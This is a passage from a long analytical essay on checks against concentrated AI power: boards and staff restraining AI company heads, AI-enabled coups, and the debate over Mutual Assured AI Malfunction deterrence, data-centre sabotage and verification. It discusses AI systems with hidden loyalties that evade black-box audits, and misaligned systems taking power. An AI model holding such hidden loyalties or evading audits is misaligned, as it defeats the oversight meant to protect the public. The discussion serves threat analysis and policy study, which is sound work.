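Like a dictator, the head of an AI developer depends on others who see only part of what he does, though he must obey the law and can resign without fearing for his life. Directors can dismiss him, senior staff can leave, and a government can withdraw contracts or permits. Where a dictator might replace a colonel, the head of a developer might move a safety team under a loyal deputy, or narrow the group that may use the company's strongest unreleased model. Each change has an innocent explanation, which is often true.

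A board resembles Boix and Svolik's council. It meets regularly, can demand documents and has formal authority to act on what it finds. But that authority may be weak in practice. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within a week he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for the company concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Outsiders still disagree about whether the directors acted on a false alarm, but either way their power to remove him depended on the staff.

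Senior staff may therefore be the stronger check. They see more than directors do, and a developer that loses its best researchers loses much of its lead. But each would rather a colleague took the risk of speaking up, so even in a large group that could resist, nobody may do so. A leader can also play them off against one another. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model of "divide and rule" in which a ruler threatens to take revenue from whoever opposes him and give it to whoever supports him. Because he can credibly make this threat to every group, he stays in power and keeps the money. A company's leader could use promotions, shares and computing time in the same way.

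Fear of outsiders can silence people too. In a 2007 model that Gehlbach and colleagues also cite, citizens tolerate bad rulers from their own ethnic or religious group because they fear that power would otherwise pass to another group. Researchers who believe that a reckless rival would win the race if their own company faltered may tolerate a lot from their chief executive for the same reason. Stronger competition between developers could therefore weaken this internal check.

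Governments have the most strength and can get more information by demanding it, but they may lose that strength without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes an "unintentional" seizure of power, in which a government comes to depend on a company's advanced AI for critical operations and whoever controls the systems gradually gains political power. No single contract would justify a confrontation, but after enough of them the government may end up like the allies in the last row of the table.

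Outside evaluators have knowledge but little power, so they help deterrence most when they report to someone who can act. If the developer chooses its evaluators and decides what they may examine, their reports will miss whatever the developer wants to hide.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

All these checks assume that the leader needs people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that he may stop needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises this worry about soldiers and police, and Davidson and colleagues extend it to officials and technicians. If AI systems can do all their work, they argue, a small group could seize power without anyone else's consent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* likewise argues that AI could reduce the number of human conspirators needed.

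In terms of Svolik's model, replacing staff with AI weakens the allies' threat to rebel in two ways. It lowers the chance that a rebellion succeeds, because a strike by researchers does little harm to a company that no longer relies on them. It also removes witnesses, since many alarms start when an employee notices something odd and tells a director. A leader can cause these effects without intending to, for example by automating a department to save money and leaving nobody in it who could object.

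Davidson and colleagues are particularly worried about three situations. A leader might have an AI workforce that is openly loyal to him instead of to his institution. A few people might have sole access to the most powerful systems. Or the systems might have hidden loyalties, meaning they appear to serve their users or the public but would favour one person or group when it mattered.

Hidden loyalties in AI systems would undermine deterrence in a way that open ones do not. A general who sees that the army's new systems obey only the president can object while objecting still works. If the loyalty is hidden, everyone believes the president's power can still be checked, although it is already entrenched. His allies see no reason to hurry and may hand over more functions because earlier systems behaved well. Because AI systems help build their successors, an undetected loyalty could spread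 to later ones. A senior engineer or a foreign intelligence service might also want to install a hidden loyalty, so the head of a company has his own reason to want the systems checked.

Checking AI models for hidden loyalties is difficult at present. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only test a model from outside seldom uncovered a narrow hidden loyalty, whereas monitoring the training data worked much better. This suggests that overseers with access to the training process are better placed to detect such loyalties than those who can only query the finished model.

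### The proposed countermeasures and their weaknesses

Some of the measures that Davidson and colleagues propose would restore the kind of check that reluctant soldiers provide. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developer's own executives and the head of state. But whoever controls training can also remove the refusal, so the rule restrains a leader only if other people can see and block changes to the systems. It is also hard to define what the systems should refuse. A system that refuses only plainly illegal orders will not help if the leader first changes the law, and one that judges legitimacy for itself might obstruct an elected government acting within its rights.

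Other measures would make the leader's conduct easier to see. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, stronger security would make secret tampering harder, and developers would tell overseers what their systems can do and what rules the systems follow. These measures work like Boix and Svolik's councils and have the same limit. An auditor's discovery is useful only if a board or government can act on it, and if the company and its customers can carry on for a while without the suspect system.

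Davidson and colleagues therefore also want several independent parties to have access to powerful AI, and governments to avoid relying on a single supplier. This comes closest to Meng's condition, because it gives the other parties means of their own. Paine's objection has some force here, because each additional party with access to a dangerous system could misuse it or let it be stolen. Putting the government in charge would weaken an ambitious chief executive but might strengthen an ambitious president. Sharing defensive systems widely and keeping the most dangerous ones under joint control would reduce the conflict between wider access and security, although the same system will often be both defensive and dangerous.

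One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* raises a different objection, arguing that a person who tried to seize power with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend, to take power. He would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. Dictators face a similar problem. Gehlbach and colleagues cite work showing that a ruler who depends on the army for repression gives it the means to overthrow him, and that his lieutenants may betray him. Believing that AI lieutenants might do the same would deter some would-be usurpers. It would not deter someone who was sure he controlled the systems, as a person who had spent years secretly arranging their loyalty likely would be.

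The countermeasures also need the consent of the leaders they would restrain. A chief executive who still depends on investors, staff and a government licence has reason to accept audits, because they reassure people who could remove him. Magaloni's dictator accepts a party for the same reason. The chief executive loses that reason as he becomes established. His allies therefore have to insist on a second supplier, access to training records and a say over who uses the strongest models while he still needs their support, even though he has given them the least cause for suspicion at that stage.

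## The case that rivals will deter a bid for AI dominance

A foreign government may be able to sabotage an AI developer's work before it is complete, even though it cannot dismiss the developer's head or persuade the engineers to resign. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on that possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when the paper came out. They argue that a state trying to be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, should expect rivals to sabotage the attempt and therefore has good reason not to try.

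### Why rivals would feel threatened either way

If the state that builds a superintelligence keeps control of it, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the state will set superhuman AI scientists and engineers to work on "superweapons", which might even undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrent. They worry less about any particular weapon than about the ability to keep inventing new ones faster than anyone else. That ability would give the state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and to keep doing so. It could promise in advance to use this power peacefully, but nobody could enforce the promise once it had won, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia, for example.

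The builder might also lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to produce their successors. This research would run at machine speed with little human oversight, so it is also a likely route to a system that nobody controls. Even the builder's allies would have reason to be alarmed by that risk.

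Together, these two dangers make it hard for the builder to reassure anyone. If a rival regards domination and a runaway system as equally ruinous, it will not care how likely the builder is to keep control, and better safety research in the leading country only replaces the risk of a runaway system with the risk of domination. The argument weakens if the rival thinks a builder that keeps control might leave it alone. But if the rival puts the chance of the builder keeping control at 90%, and the chance of the builder then leaving it alone at 50%, its risk of ruin is still 55%, far more than any government would knowingly accept.

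### Why AI projects are open to disruption

Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it would rather spend on staying ahead.

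Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe security similarly. They cite a five-level scale, whose top level means that a developer can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three. However, poor security also makes theft easy, and a state that can steal its rival's best model may see no need for sabotage.

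### The argument in steps

The argument for MAIM comes down to five premises.

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and either outcome would threaten their survival (empirical).
2. Rivals will understand this, and will notice a serious attempt before it succeeds (empirical).
3. Rivals can disrupt the attempt in time (empirical).
4. A rival that fears for its survival will prefer disrupting the attempt to letting it succeed, even at some risk of war (incentives).
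5. A state that expects disruption will prefer holding back to pressing on or fighting (incentives).

If all five premises are true, no well-informed state will bid for dominance. Satellite pictures, stolen documents and the progress of AI itself can provide evidence about the empirical premises. The premises about incentives are harder to check, because no government has yet faced the choice.

The last premise is stronger than it seems. Sabotage deters mainly by denial, which means making a bid less likely to succeed. Suppose a bid for dominance costs 10 and, without interference, has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. If sabotage only stops the project, it deters the bid only if it is at least 80% likely to work. If the prize is worth 1,000, sabotage must be at least 98% likely to work. Lasting dominance over every other state is about as large a prize as there could be, so the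 saboteurs would have to be extremely reliable or able to inflict further losses.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts probabilities on a shorter version of the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He thinks it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI development seriously enough to delay it by six months. If it attacked, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three steps hold is therefore only about 25%, even though each is more likely than not.

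These figures are one researcher's judgements. They imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, a failure of MAIM that could lead to a war between nuclear powers. The 30% chance that China does not expect to lose its power is harder to interpret. China might be right, in which case there would be less to deter, or it might realise its mistake too late.

### The ladder and the measures meant to steady it

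Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that rises from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on the facilities, which they treat as a last resort. A low step shows the builder that a rival is alarmed and leaves time to negotiate before anyone takes a higher one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the ladder would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to divert resources to defending its project, and if it also refused all talks, its rivals would learn something about its intentions.

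The ladder could also make matters worse if states misread each other, so the proposal has them explain in advance what they might respond to and how. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the most severe threats to an intelligence recursion, because "AGI" is too vague a threshold to guide anyone's behaviour. This also provides the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needed, since a state could keep using AI in its hospitals, factories and armed forces without expecting sabotage, as long as it did not hand over AI research entirely to machines.

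States would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. They would avoid fortifying the sites in ways that rivals might take for preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. This would leave some of a country's most valuable machines exposed. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles because each felt safer if neither could expect to survive a nuclear exchange unharmed.

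The AI version has a difficulty that the missile treaty lacked, because Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which requires tighter security around the same systems. A data centre that a foreign intelligence service can penetrate may also be open to a criminal group. Inspections and chips that report their location could eventually let states watch each other without relying on weak security, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will push governments to accept these checks.

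### A description or a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a strategic condition, not advocating attacks. They are less consistent about whether the condition exists yet. They write in the abstract that MAIM "already" describes the position of the leading AI powers, but in the paper's FAQ that it "may soon exist". The difference matters to a government deciding today whether to start a crash programme, because rivals cannot deter it with a threat they have not yet thought of.

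Delaney distinguishes between predicting that threats of sabotage will restrain states and arguing that people should try to create such a balance and make it stable. He points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* does both. Writing six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja lean further towards recommendation, calling MAIM "our best option" and describing the threat of sabotage as a proportionate response to a bid for total power. People can consistently recommend a threat while hoping that nobody carries it out, as supporters of nuclear deterrence have done for decades. But they have to accept some chance that a state will act on the threat, so they can only partly defend themselves by saying that they are just describing how states behave.

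The idea of attacking data centres also predates MAIM. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that the parties to a moratorium on advanced AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He proposed strikes to enforce an agreement, whereas under MAIM states can threaten them without one.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

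The name MAIM deliberately echoes MAD, or mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in retaliation. MAIM works quite differently from MAD, and Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel a teaching aid and insist that their argument rests on features of AI.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards sole possession of superintelligence |
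| What the response does | Devastates the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
| What the responder must know | Who attacked | Which project is dangerous, and how far along it is |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres and supply chains |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war | Some years without a bid for dominance |

Under nuclear deterrence, both sides can own the weapons but face retaliation if they use them. MAIM has to work before a state completes a superintelligence, because that state might then be beyond punishment. This makes the threat more credible in one respect, since a government that sabotages an unfinished project may still save itself, while a president whose country has just suffered a nuclear attack gains little by killing millions of people in return.

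The disadvantage is that the government must act against a state that has not yet harmed it, based on evidence about a machine that does not yet exist. A nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that someone has crossed a line. Wildeford says in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that this clarity is one reason MAD works, and critics doubt that AI development offers an equally clear signal.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM does not need attribution, since the prospect of sabotage discourages developers whoever the saboteur is. That seems right for denial. But the escalation ladder is supposed to send messages, and a developer that cannot tell sabotage from a faulty cooling system does not receive them.

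Proponents of MAIM prefer to compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports the premise that states will attack a project they fear. It gives less support to the premise that the threatened state will then hold back, because Iran kept enriching uranium for years after sabotage damaged its centrifuges. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the United States or China.

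### The trap in a crash programme

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reached part of the same conclusion three months before *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue against the proposal that the United States should race to superintelligence with a government programme like the Manhattan Project. For the sake of argument, they grant the proposal's assumptions that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and put their own survival first. But if the United States can foresee that advantage, so can China and Russia, and they would see the American programme as a threat to their existence. A limited attack on it might then seem less dangerous to them than waiting, particularly if they thought they could keep the fighting from going nuclear.

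Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to. It might keep the programme secret, which is unlikely given the buildings, electricity and chips involved. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Spying would not solve the problem either, because the United States gains no lead if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

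One of their examples shows how a sensible government could still decide to race. The government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building one. If it considers both outcomes equally ruinous, it should build. The example leaves out the risk of war. Adding a 15% chance that building provokes a ruinous war raises the total risk of building to 23.5%, which makes holding back the safer choice. Deterrence is supposed to work on a frightened state in this way, but the result depends on a probability of war that no government could estimate with much confidence.

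Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. They propose a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be greater than one in two.

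They suggest that fear of conflict "may be enforcement enough" for a treaty, which comes close to MAIM, but they don't recommend threats. Their agreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is slightly weaker evidence because the latter's later paper thanks Katzke for contributing to its draft. Both arguments also assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. If it would not, a state has less reason to race and its rivals have less reason to attack.

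### Deterrence with a time limit

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also start from the view they oppose and alter its payoffs one at a time. In that view, a state gets 4 by racing alone, 3 from mutual restraint, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They cut the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because a race would multiply the chances of catastrophe. They then cut the payoff from racing alone to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. Finally, they raise the payoff from mutual restraint to 5, and the game becomes a trust dilemma.

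They say only the order of the numbers matters, and their order shows that the case for restraint depends mostly on the final change. Before that change, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, so a state with any doubt about its rival is still better off racing. They justify the change by citing the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, so the final table is not evidence that deterrence will succeed.

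They see promise in MAIM but leave open whether states should pursue it, and they are much more confident about cooperation. One reason for their caution is that the threat of sabotage will probably weaken over time. Sabotage can delay projects that depend on huge data centres, but it does little to stop researchers from finding more efficient methods or engineers from designing better chips. With those gains, and with training spread across many sites, a state may be able to pass today's frontier without a large target for rivals to attack. Even if rivals can disrupt an attempt in time this year, they could lose that ability within a few years.

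The threat could also become more dangerous before it fades. If developers use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, covert sabotage may stop working, leaving missile strikes as the only option. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced system there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM can restrain leaders only if those on both sides already believe in it, and a leader who does not may blunder into a confrontation. They cannot say whether these dangers make nuclear war more likely than an open race would.

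They are also unsure how deterrence would affect the risk of losing control of AI. It would give researchers more years to learn how to make advanced systems safe. But rival states might use that time to train their systems to outmanoeuvre an enemy, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes an AI system dangerous to its owners.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend MAIM to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that each can verify. If quiet sabotage stops working before then, a government that fears a rival's project will have to choose between attacking it openly and letting it finish.

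## The case that the threat of sabotage is not credible

Critics of MAIM doubt that a government facing that choice would attack. If the builder doubts it too, the threat won't deter the builder. Peter Wildeford and researchers at RAND and MIRI raised this objection soon after the proposal appeared. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their essay to answer such criticisms. Their answers are more convincing for the quiet sabotage at the bottom of the escalation ladder than for the open attacks at the top.

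### Whether sabotage can do more than delay

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither government would dare to launch a nuclear attack, and a smaller one would leave most of the other's AI programme intact.

Past sabotage gives some support to the view that the threat is not credible. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have. MIRI points out that a developer can restore the last sound copy from a damaged training run, so a saboteur destroys only the work done since. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but MIRI's analyst had yet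 to see it stop either. He calls the sample limited, and the results also depend on how much damage the organisers let an attack do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a bid for dominance. How useful it is depends on who gains from the delay. Suppose the leader is a year ahead and each successful operation sets it back four months. Three operations let a rival catch up if the rival keeps working at full speed, but the gap remains if the leader's own sabotage delays the rival by just as much. The rival may also not get three chances. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether states can keep repeating sabotage, since they may run out of methods as the victim strengthens its defences.

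Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its AI programme for fear of sabotage loses roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed. It might as well continue, and better sabotage would not solve this problem. In the earlier example, a bid for dominance cost 10, and an 80% chance of sabotage was enough to deter it. If the state has already spent the 10, stopping saves nothing, and only the certainty of sabotage will deter it.

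This argument assumes that the state making the threat wants the other side to stop its whole programme. Hendrycks and Khoja would reserve the most severe threats for an intelligence recursion. A state that complied could then keep running its data centres and selling AI services, while a state that refused might lose both. That gives it a reason to comply only if the saboteur could really destroy both, which Mazarr doubts.

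Sabotage might work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that if China tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have, the United States might not trust the model with the military tasks on which a decisive advantage depends. A false claim would take little effort. But the Americans could check the model or train another, so this too would probably only delay the United States.

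### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises on data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Early on, Amazon said that recovery could take at least a day (Fox Business, *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*). Six months later, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon's Bahrain operation was effectively offline and that the company could not recover the data in one of its three Emirati zones.

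The strikes did much less damage to Amazon as a whole than to the sites. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as local and limited, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Amazon also committed $220 billion to new infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas. The host countries may have more to lose, because the long outage is testing the Gulf's multibillion-dollar AI plans, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

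These drone strikes put expensive buildings out of use for months, which supports the claim that data centres are exposed. But Amazon carried on elsewhere, which fits Mazarr's argument about the number of targets. A leading AI project might suffer more than Amazon did, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips working together and would be harder to move than a bank's website.

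The strikes are weaker evidence about escalation. American and Israeli forces were already attacking Iran, so the drones did not start a war, and they hit buildings in two smaller countries, not in the United States. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there, and the company would not comment on the claim. The strikes show that a state at war may treat a commercial data centre as a military target, but they are little evidence that a state at peace would strike one inside a nuclear power.

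### Knowing when to act

A threatener also has to know when to carry out its threat. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. It must be impossible to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the threatener must be able to monitor the line and tell the other side clearly where it is.

Wildeford expects AI development to fail this test because of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small to justify an attack. Suppose AI systems take over another tenth of a company's research every three months. After a year they do 40% of it, and after two and a half years they do it all. Each quarter differs little from the last, so a rival that would have responded to a sudden jump may never see a clear moment to act.

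Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line, the intelligence recursion, but companies may already be approaching it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. MIRI objects that a state that waits for full automation has almost no margin for error. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because training a model to be better at ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research.

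In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that although nobody has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that intrusions would go unpunished.

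These examples show that a vague threat can deter. But everyone recognises a blackout or an intruding aircraft, even if nobody knows how serious the incident must be to bring retaliation. The automation of research may involve no such recognisable event. The threatening state then faces uncertainty as well as the target, because its generals have to persuade their leader that this quarter, unlike the last, calls for an attack.

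MIRI also finds the proposal circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they cannot make the threat convincing without information that only inspections would provide. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with ordinary spying and develop into inspections. That would solve this problem if spying revealed enough, but *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) disputes that it would.

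### Safe from thieves but open to rivals

In the MAIM-like world that Barnett and Scher call "Threat of Sabotage", rival states would rely on spies to monitor AI companies. The companies would therefore need enough security to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but not so much that those states could no longer see their progress and interfere with it.

Each half of this requirement has a good reason behind it. Thieves can copy a stolen model as often as they like, and they may have no data centres to sabotage and no fear of punishment. But if a company keeps everyone out, rival governments have to guess what it is building and may assume the worst.

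The requirement can be met only while states are much better at breaking in than criminals are. AI may shrink that advantage by giving small groups skills that used to require an intelligence agency. Rival states may also steal what they are only supposed to watch. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford's article, says theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. A rival that has stolen the leader's best model may feel safer, but the leader then has a strong reason to tighten its security.

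Barnett and Scher say that stability depends on visibility, the capacity for sabotage, and breakout time, which is how long a state needs to advance secretly beyond what others will tolerate. Its rivals must notice and respond within that time. If a breakout takes six months and rivals need three months to notice it and two to act, they have one month to spare. States could gain more time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as naval powers destroyed some of their own warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could also let each other monitor their projects, so that companies could shut out both spies and thieves. With either measure, states would be relying on an agreement as well as on threats.

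### Why a rising power cannot easily promise restraint

The leading state could instead try to remove its rivals' motive for sabotage by promising not to abuse its future strength. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why such promises fail, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops the idea. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But if one side is growing stronger, it can later demand better terms. The other side knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

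Suppose a rising state and a declining one have 100 to divide between them, with 20 available now and 80 later. The winner of a war takes everything not yet divided, and each side loses 15 by fighting. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now, but its chance will drop to 10% once the rising state has more advanced AI.

| | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 60 − 15 = 45 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
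| Peace, if the rising state keeps a promise to share equally | 50 | 50 |
| Peace, if the rising state later takes all it can | at most 20 | at least 80 |

Both states would do better under the promise than in a war. But to keep it, the rising state would have to hand over at least 30 of the later 80, and by then nothing could make it do so. A war then would bring the declining state 10% of 80, minus the 15 it would lose by fighting, for a net loss of 7, so it would have to accept whatever the rising state offered, even nothing. The rising state cannot make up for this in advance, because it has only 20 to give now. Even if it sincerely intends to share later, it cannot prove that. The declining state therefore expects at most 20 from peace and 45 from war, so it fights.

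The result depends on how far and how fast power shifts. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could still insist on 25 later, which with the 20 available now would make 45, as much as it would get from fighting. Much of the disagreement about MAIM is over which case AI resembles. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers anyone absolute dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could let one state leap ahead. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

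The declining state also does better to accept decline if the damage it would suffer from fighting exceeds 40. A nuclear war would surely do more damage than that, so the theory does not predict that a nuclear power will attack another whenever it falls behind.

### Whether sabotage would lead to war

A declining state can take preventive action, meaning an attack or sabotage intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Sabotage appeals to such a state because it is much less risky than an attack. Wildeford doubts that the risk would stay low. He cites a 2018 American nuclear policy review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now.

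Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat to retaliate for attacks on the power grid as proof that vague red lines can deter. But if fear of American retaliation has protected the grid, it could also protect American data centres by deterring the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

Frequent false alarms are another danger. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides must always be ready to strike first, and he and his RAND colleagues expect each to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Suppose each of two states has a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to break out. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 26% over three years and 64% over ten.

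Such a mistake need not cause a war, because a state can start low on the escalation ladder. But Delaney warns that because AI systems are closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, the victim may see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be as an open question.

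Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that without MAIM, rivals would still fear each other and misread each other's progress, but would have no agreed escalation ladder to slow them down. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares MAIM with an ordinary peace.

Mazarr proposes a different policy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by attacking it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

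Mazarr thinks a hardened data centre is a reason for everyone to stay calm, but under MAIM, rivals may take it as preparation for a bid for dominance, and they can't easily tell whether they are right. He concedes that promises alone would not be enough, since the two countries trust each other too little. His policy of resilience also relies on gradual progress. If a recursion suddenly put one state far ahead, its hardened data centres would make that state harder to stop.

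### Whether leaders would take the danger seriously

Leaders will not threaten sabotage unless they believe that superintelligence is coming. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction as long as it remains theoretical. Even a leader who took it seriously might not go to war with a nuclear power to stop research that looks harmless. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A government that holds this view has little reason to risk a war over a rival's training run.

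Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence and military agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and hardly need a theory of superintelligence to justify it. They also think Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones. These points are convincing about preparations, but agencies prepare many attacks that their governments never order. A missile strike on a data centre would need approval from a leader who accepted the whole argument.

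They also expect opinion to change, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments adopted it after the destruction of two cities had shown everyone what the weapons could do. Leaders may not see a comparable demonstration of superintelligence while there is still time to prevent it.

Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, so the threat would be most credible when little time was left to negotiate.

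Convincing leaders earlier has risks too. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make states more likely to go to war over AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, responds in *Import AI 430* (2025) that the race will make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He argues that if people who advise governments explain how much powerful AI could change the world, they may create the fear that leads to an attack, but if they keep quiet, they have to hope that the machines will bring stability when they arrive.

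## The case that restraint needs verification

A government that dares not attack a rival's data centres can still punish it for breaking an agreement by racing too. This is far less dangerous than a missile strike, and the threat is easier to believe because a state that finds its rival racing usually does better to race as well. But a state can only respond to a breach that it notices. The third camp therefore argues that restraint depends on verification, and two game-theoretic studies from RAND help show what verification must achieve.

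### When both countries would rather hold back

Abraham and colleagues model a race in which exactly one of two countries builds AGI, and each chooses its pace without knowing the other's choice. As before, A is the winner's payoff, B is the loser's, *x* is the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, and *c* is the loss to both if either accelerates. Each country's expected payoffs are as follows.

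| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is careful** | 0.5A + 0.5B | *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c* |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c* | 0.5A + 0.5B − *c* |

With the values used earlier (A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.25), the dividing line was *c* = 2. The next table shows one case on each side of it.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
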